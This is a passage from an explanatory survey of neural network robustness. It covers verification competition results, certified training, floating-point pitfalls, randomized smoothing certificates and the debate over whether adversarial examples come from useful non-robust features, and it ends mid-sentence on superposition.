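Verifiers can't necessarily handle every network of this size, because the difficulty also depends on the perturbation set and the number of inputs. The specifications for VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A verifier has to split only on units that are on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others, and a small enough set leaves few of these, however large the network is. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but they have only five inputs, so the verifier can cut the input ranges into small pieces and examine each separately.

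Transformer classifiers that take whole images were much smaller. The benchmark has two, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads each. An attention head sets how much each piece of the input influences the others. The proposers, again the α,β-CROWN team, had simplified the networks to make them verifiable. The specifications allow a change of only one brightness level (ε = 1/255) to CIFAR-10 images, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 specifications within 100 seconds each. The proposers had already removed the images that a simpler method could verify and those that PGD could break.

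Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials and a division. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases, on and off, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each, so the split removes all of its approximation error. Splitting the range of a product only reduces the error, because the product is still not linear on the smaller ranges, and the verifier may need many splits to make the error small enough.

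Memory is another limit, because ordinary implementations of interval bounds and CROWN keep the network's weights and all the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads these numbers over several processors, using methods adapted from the training of large models.

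Some benchmarks use perturbation sets that are more realistic than a limit on how much each pixel can change, though the sets can be very small. In one, a camera in a room moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns slightly, and the classifier must still recognise the object in front of the camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 specifications and found counterexamples for six.

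### Language models

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, covers two classifiers that could serve as filters for a chatbot. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units then classifies. The proposers automatically generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The specification requires the small network to give every point in the box the right label.

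α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the small network but not Sentence-BERT, and a rewording that the proposers did not generate may fall outside the box. The counterexamples have a similar weakness, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence at all.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to a whole language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters in 12 blocks. Given a text, GPT-2 scores each of the 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The goal is to prove that the highest-scoring token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly.

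Comparing bounds for all 50,257 tokens would take a long time, so the method does this only for the 20 leading ones. For the rest it uses a cruder limit. The score of a token c is the product of two vectors, h · w, where h is the model's final internal state and w belongs to the token. The score can therefore change by at most

length of w × length of the change in h.

If this is too little for c to catch up with the leader, the prover rules out c. A successful proof covers only one token after one text. It allows only small shifts in the numbers that represent the words, and replacing a word usually shifts them much more.

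Other researchers are extending zonotopes to such models. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, and their colleague Thanh Le proposed *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards enclosing the internal values of large GPT models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models, and notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but give up completeness to remain fast enough.

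### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In adversarial training, PGD may miss the worst permitted change, so the training loss may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training instead uses interval bounds to calculate a loss that no permitted change can exceed. Because the bounds are loose, this loss is usually higher than the true worst case. Lowering it trains the network to classify images correctly and to keep its bounds tight.

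In theory, networks with tight interval bounds exist for almost any task. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a result that extends the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Under this result, for a given network there is another that behaves almost the same and that interval bounds can prove robust. But the construction in the proof probably produces a network of exponential size, so it doesn't help in practice.

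Certified training lowers accuracy because the network has to guard against combinations of values that cannot occur together. A recent method, MTL-IBP, reduces this drop by training on a weighted mixture of the PGD loss and the interval loss. Kaulen used it to train six classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

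| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
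| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A network's robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its certified accuracy plus the share of images on which the prover timed out. For Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD for the same ε was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under their longest attack. It may well be more robust than Kaulen's, but 45.8% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

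At ε = 2/255, it is unknown whether the wide or the standard network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on some images. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower, but its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, while the standard network's is at most 72.62%. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and at 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts used nearly 35 days of computing.

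Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into a benchmark for the competition, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call the program "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what you want, often without studying the code. It combines most of the known methods, including zonotopes, α-style slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

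The same university also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak first published years earlier. It came eleventh and gave 58 incorrect answers, while Vibecheck gave none.

Anyone can check Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the network on them, without trusting its code. The 1,947 proofs do rely on its code being correct. A bug that made a bound slightly too tight could cause Vibecheck to report a false specification as proved, and in most cases nobody would notice.

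The best evidence on Vibecheck's soundness comes from false specifications it failed to refute, since an unsound verifier would be likely to claim proofs of these. SoundnessBench consists partly of networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Vibecheck therefore failed to refute at least 20 false specifications across the two benchmarks, and it did not claim to have proved any of them.

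A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers because its proposer built the networks from logical formulas, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. Vibecheck got all 100 answers right. SuperSimple, which relies on widely used code for its bounds, gave 14 incorrect answers.

So the results give no reason to trust Vibecheck less than hand-written verifiers. But they do not show that it is sound, just as failed attacks do not show that a classifier is robust. Twenty traps are a small sample for a program that reported nearly 2,000 proofs.

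Other verifiers' counts of incorrect answers also need some interpretation. A last-minute bug that spoiled Agate's counterexamples caused some of its 955 incorrect answers, so not all of them were false proofs. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 incorrect answers on safeNLP and the rest on SoundnessBench. If it had given no answer in those cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth. The winner's only incorrect answer was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

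A low count of incorrect answers can be misleading too. SobolBox samples many inputs, looks for the highest and lowest outputs near them, and reports a specification as proved if those outputs stay within its limits. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. They still earned points in 204 cases, and the organisers marked only two of SobolBox's answers as incorrect.

ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer specifications, while the winner claimed 123. No one refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's proposers removed most images that had adversarial examples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 specifications are true.

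### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something false about the network that users run. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

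SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the output never falls when x rises. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to 15.00000286 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A correct proof that the exact formula never decreases therefore does not hold for the program that computes it.

The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may round differently. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines. Manino and colleagues write that these differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. Attackers who know about the differences could look for inputs close to the point where the label changes.

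One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always includes the exact one. PyRAT's developers say their program is sound in this way on ordinary processors. In 2026 they chose a machine with a graphics processor, which runs much faster, but they do not claim that the program is sound on that hardware.

Another remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, users have to choose between verifiers that handle whole networks but mostly ignore rounding and verifiers that model rounding but fail on all but the smallest examples.

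Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that were very slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one verifier could correctly prove a specification while another received points for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample whose output violates the specification only when they allow an error of 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't be used to mark another verifier's proof as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so the result in very close cases still depends on the software.

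### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could make its proofs as easy to check as its counterexamples by writing them down. For the small network and the limit of 2.5, the record would list the three final cases and the inequality that settles each one. A separate program would check that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows from the formulas. Using exact fractions would avoid rounding errors in the proof, though not in the network.

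The checking program doesn't have to choose which unit to split or find good values for α and β, so it can be short enough for people to examine closely. Users would then have to trust only this program, whether a person or an AI model had written the verifier. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing such proofs in 2022, and the NeuralSAT team has published another. VNN-COMP doesn't require these proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

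Mathematicians have more experience with machine-checked proofs, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Louadi, 2026) describes the work that remains once checking is automatic. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that a computer had fully checked. Four weeks later, experts still disagreed about whether the formal statement of one result meant what OpenAI claimed.

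The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people had to read took up only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements contained 218 custom definitions that only an expert could judge. Specifications for neural networks are often shorter, but an expert still has to judge, for example, whether a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement is enough for a particular robot.

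## Certified image classifiers: guarantees from random noise

The verifiers in the competition work through a network's formulas, so the size and design of the network limit what they can prove. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the result.

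*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. Its proof comes from differential privacy, which protects the people in a database by adding enough noise that changing one record barely affects the probability of any result. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its defence was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, but the radius it guaranteed was much smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the largest radius that the vote alone can guarantee.

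### The theorem

Call the original network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when every pixel value of the image x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem says that g gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

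R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the standard normal distribution lies below 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof asks how badly an unknown f could behave. Suppose there are only two labels, and f calls 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign". An attacker now moves the image by a distance d, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The vote suffers most if the 10% of wrong answers lie where the moving cloud is heading. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 1.28σ ahead of the original image, with "stop sign" on the near side. After the move, the boundary is only 1.28σ − d ahead, and the share of "stop sign" votes is

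Φ(1.28 − d/σ).

At d = 0.3, the vote share is still 75%. It falls to 50% at d = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, which is the certified radius. Any other f that starts with 90% of the votes keeps at least as large a share at each distance.

The proof uses only f's votes, so f can be a network of any size or design. It also shows why nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because the flat-boundary classifier produces the same votes and its answer changes just beyond R.

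### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, certify the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

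The last step uses the fact that p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A. Step 2 needs new copies because a label that came first in a small sample may have done so partly by luck. If the classifier assigns the candidate label to 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.897, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of 0.64.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance, over the random noise, that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer can change. It applies to each image separately, so 1,000 runs may produce one false certificate on average, and nothing marks it as false. An attacker can't raise this chance by choosing a difficult image, as long as the noise is unpredictable.

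The number of noisy copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the cap is 3.2σ. A larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy photographs because it was not trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Neither model needed further training. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

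This defence comes with a certificate that holds against any attack within the radius, unlike the diffusion-based defences that Kassis and colleagues broke in 2025.

Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results on ImageNet by removing it all in one step. The usual process adds realistic details that may belong to a different object. A single step produces a blurrier picture that is more faithful to the original.

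The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several L2 radii, for pixel values between 0 and 1. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change a single value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Test images | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% | 500 | 100,000 |
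| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – | 500 | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 100 | 10,000 |

Lecuyer and colleagues' method had certified 16% at radius 0.5.

Each figure is the best from several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The classifier that gave Carlini and colleagues 13.1% at radius 3 certified only 50.0% at radius 0.5, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 60.0%, compared with 82.8% at the lowest noise level. (Cohen and colleagues' summary table attributes their 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5. That must be a slip, since 100,000 unanimous votes at that noise level certify only 1.9.)

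In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved the denoising approach with a form of adversarial training. They used gradient steps like those of PGD to find noise that the denoiser removes badly, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. Their figures are the highest in the table, but they used only 100 test images, so the 64% at radius 1 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That figure is better compared with the 59% they got when they ran Carlini and colleagues' method themselves, using a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images.

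Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. They report beating Carlini and colleagues' method at every radius, but they ran that method with a smaller classifier, which certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' original result was 71.1%, well above the new network's 64.0%. The clearest gain is in speed. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies took 6 seconds with the faster version of the new network, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds with the separate denoiser.

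### Comparison with exact verification

The main advantage of smoothing is that it can handle large networks. Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a transformer classifier with 305 million. Their classifier has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer image classifier in the 2026 verification competition.

The guarantee covers only g. The base network f may be as easy to fool as before, so a developer who certifies g but then runs f alone to save time has no guarantee. A real system can only approximate g, because g is defined by infinitely many votes. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues ran a faster procedure, which took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by altering an image, within the certified radius,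 so that the vote is nearly even. The system will rarely give a wrong label there, but abstaining is still a problem when, for example, a car needs to identify a stop sign.

Certifying an image takes far more computation than classifying it. In the original experiments, each certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a formula that estimates how noise affects the network's output, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They argue that the guarantee still holds. But their formula treats most of the network as linear near the image, which is accurate only for small noise, and at σ = 0.5 the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a typical L2 length of 194. Their confidence limit covers the error from sampling the formula's output,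 but not the error in the formula itself, so a certificate could be too large if the formula overestimates p_A.

Developers can also get certificates without random votes by building a network whose scores change by at most K times the L2 distance an image moves. The gap between the top two scores then gives a certified radius directly, with one run of the network and no sampling error. It is difficult to keep K small without making the network inaccurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, eight percentage points more than earlier networks of this kind. That is still below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019.

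### Changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is poorly suited to L-infinity limits. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing each by one brightness level moves the image by √150,528 / 255 = 1.52 in L2 distance. A certificate for ε = 1/255 therefore needs a radius of 1.52, and one for ε = 8/255 needs 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, a radius of 12.2 would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

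The problem is milder on small images. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.43 is enough for ε = 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 after training the classifier further. That nearly matches Kaulen's 66.04% for ε = 2/255, although Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on many more photographs. For ε = 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and their certified accuracy had already fallen to 35.5% at radius 1.

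Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution certifies a fixed L-infinity limit for every base classifier, the noise it adds to most pixels must grow with the square root of the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures of the same scene can tolerate more noise, so higher resolution alone need not make the problem worse. But the noise can still be too strong for the classifier to recognise anything.

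### Votes that break the theorem

The theorem is simple enough that developers may apply it to systems it doesn't cover. For example, they might be tempted to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the confident votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates.

In their simplest example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the network labels negative numbers 0 and positive numbers 1. The network is confident only below −1 and above 1, so the system discards noisy copies that fall in between. For the input −0.1, 18.4% of the noisy copies fall below −1 and 13.6% above 1. Label 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19, even though the vote changes at zero, only 0.1 from the input.

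The formula requires shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones. With p_A = 0.184 and p_B = 0.136, it gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues found the same error in practice when they applied the shortcut to the confidence filter of AuditVotes, a published system. The label changed inside radii that were supposed to be safe. Discarding is harmless for some filters, such as those that keep a convex region of inputs (one with no holes or dents), but the vote shares alone are not enough to tell whether a filter is one of these.

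### Other attacks and generated text

The type of noise determines which changes the guarantee covers. Lecuyer and colleagues also used Laplace noise, which suits guarantees that limit the total size of all pixel changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the idea to data poisoning and provides a certificate against an attacker who changes training labels.

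Randomized smoothing is hard to apply to language models because they produce sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and because Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) solves the first problem for models that answer questions about images. A second program sorts each answer into a class, such as harmful or harmless, and the smoothed system returns the most common class. The certificate guarantees that changes to the image within an L2 radius will not change the answer's class, though they may change its wording. It does not cover changes to the user's words, and it depends on how reliably the second program sorts the answers.

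## Experiments on why attacks work: hidden predictive patterns and overlapping features

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a given distance can succeed, but it does not explain why attacks on ordinary networks succeed so easily. The linear explanation shows how tiny changes add up, but not which patterns a network responds to or why it learned them. Researchers have since tested two further explanations. The first is that images contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the label. The second is that networks store more features than they can keep separate, so changing one feature disturbs others.

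### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the first answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

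E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted change δ:

E[ minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

S is the set of permitted changes. A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and an attacker can make the second average negative.

Suppose a network has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). One feature measures ear shape and is +1 for 90% of cats and −1 for the rest, with the reverse for dogs, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.7. A second feature measures a faint texture and has the right sign for 95% of the images, so its usefulness is 0.9. But if the attacker can shift it by 2, its robust usefulness is −1.1, which means that under attack it points to the wrong class on average.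 Ordinary training rewards only usefulness without an attack, so it favours the texture. Adversarial training penalises the network for relying on it.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every dog gets the target "frog".
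3. Use PGD to alter each image until the network gives it the target label. The L2 limit is 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value if the attack spreads the change evenly.
4. Replace the image's label with the target. The training set now contains pictures that look like dogs and carry the label "frog".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

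They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds. (With random targets, the draw occasionally picks the true class.)

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

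The new network had never seen a correctly labelled dog, yet it often recognised real ones. The argument from the fixed version runs as follows:

1. The attack is too small to reverse the robust features, so every clue that a person can see in the training images points to the wrong label. A network that learned only from those clues would call a real dog a frog.
2. The new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while guessing would give 10%.
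3. It must therefore have learned something from PGD's changes that also predicts the correct label in unaltered images.
4. PGD chose those changes because they moved the first network's output, so the first network relied on the same patterns.

PGD attacks on ordinary networks therefore work at least partly by reversing features that help with classification. A control experiment supports this: when Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3, the new networks reached only 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones.

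The argument also offers an explanation for why attacks on one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar images find similar patterns, so reversing a pattern fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target images. The better a kind of network learned from those images, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same kind.

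They then ran the opposite experiment, removing the non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they started from another random image and altered it until both produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered image had the training image's features that the robust network used, and anything else in it came from the unrelated starting image. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.2% under attack at an L2 limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 4.5% under attack, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 82.5%. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the 48.2% by no more than two percentage points. Changing only the data removed some of the vulnerability, so part of it comes from the data.

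### The 2019 debate

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to these experiments, together with replies. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) questioned the first premise. An attack cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. For example, a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs is uncorrelated with the new labels when the targets are random. If PGD then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each target, it becomes weakly correlated with the new labels, and a network can learn from that correlation.

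Goh measured this leak by training a linear classifier on ten robust features only. With random targets it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain a good part of the 63.3% total for that dataset. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed targets the classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In that version, a dog's feature moves only from −1 to −0.9, so it still points away from the class that the new label names. The fixed version is therefore the better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

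Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was only copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Discussion and Author Responses*, 2019) answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It can copy the features the first one used, but if those features were useless on real images, the second network would fail on those images.

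*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) accepted the experiment but showed that its conclusion does not cover all adversarial examples. PGD lowers the loss for the target label on one network. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the loss for the correct label on ten other networks, to find changes that fool only the first network. The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on relabelled images with fixed targets, measured first against the correct labels and then against the shifted labels, where a dog is labelled as a frog.

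| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing about real frogs from Nakkiran's changes. It learned from what was visible in the images, so it classified real dogs as frogs. These adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network.

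In a second example, attacks work even though the data contain no hidden patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white except for slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

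In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claimed that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples, because some come from features that help with classification. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other models, and that models trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary data, which fits the link between transfer and useful features.

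Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that matches it on all real images, for example by adding a term that is zero on those images and changes steeply nearby. Goh made a similar point about mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the features were mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail the test, as it did with Nakkiran's images.

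*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that even the sceptics could not refute the empirical argument and ended up extending it. That is right about the relabelling experiment, but Nakkiran's attack limits what follows from it. The distinction between bugs and non-robust features matters for developers, who may be able to remove bugs with better training, such as stopping before the network memorises wrong labels. Non-robust features are more persistent because they raise accuracy on the test set, so a developer who picks the network with the highest average accuracy tends to pick one that uses them.

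### Gradients that people can recognise

If adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that people cannot see, the patterns it still uses should look more familiar. Ilyas and colleagues report that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had already observed this in the gradients. A picture of the gradient with respect to the pixels looks like noise for an ordinary network, but tends to show meaningful parts of the image for an adversarially trained one. In a separate 2019 paper, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also have internal units that correspond more often to things people can name.

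Ilyas and colleagues showed how this can happen by proving a theorem about a much simpler problem. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, whose means are 1 and 0.1 for one class and −1 and −0.1 for the other. The first number has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier multiplies each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and uses the sign of the total. It is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the two numbers by an L2 distance of 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%, almost entirely by changing the second number.

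According to the theorem, robust training leads to the same rule, except that it replaces each variance v with a larger value:

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4).

Here λ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 25, for example, the weights become 0.93 and 1.95. Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to 88.6%, but accuracy under the same attack is 77%.

The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. The line between the class means has direction (1, 0.1). The ordinary classifier's gradient, (1, 40), is at 83 degrees to that line, and the robust classifier's is at 59 degrees. Following the robust gradient therefore does more to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. For an image, that would mean adding something a person associates with the other class. The theorem covers only bell-shaped data and classifiers of this kind, so it is only an analogy for image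 networks.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation of its output cannot be both easy to understand and faithful to the network. For example, an interpretability tool that highlights a dog's ears may leave out the texture that determined the label.

### Features that share directions

The second answer begins with how a network stores features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) sought to explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They treated each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 by allowing some overlap between their directions, which is called superposition.

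Overlap causes false readings. Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. The layer's values are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and a later layer that reads feature j receives

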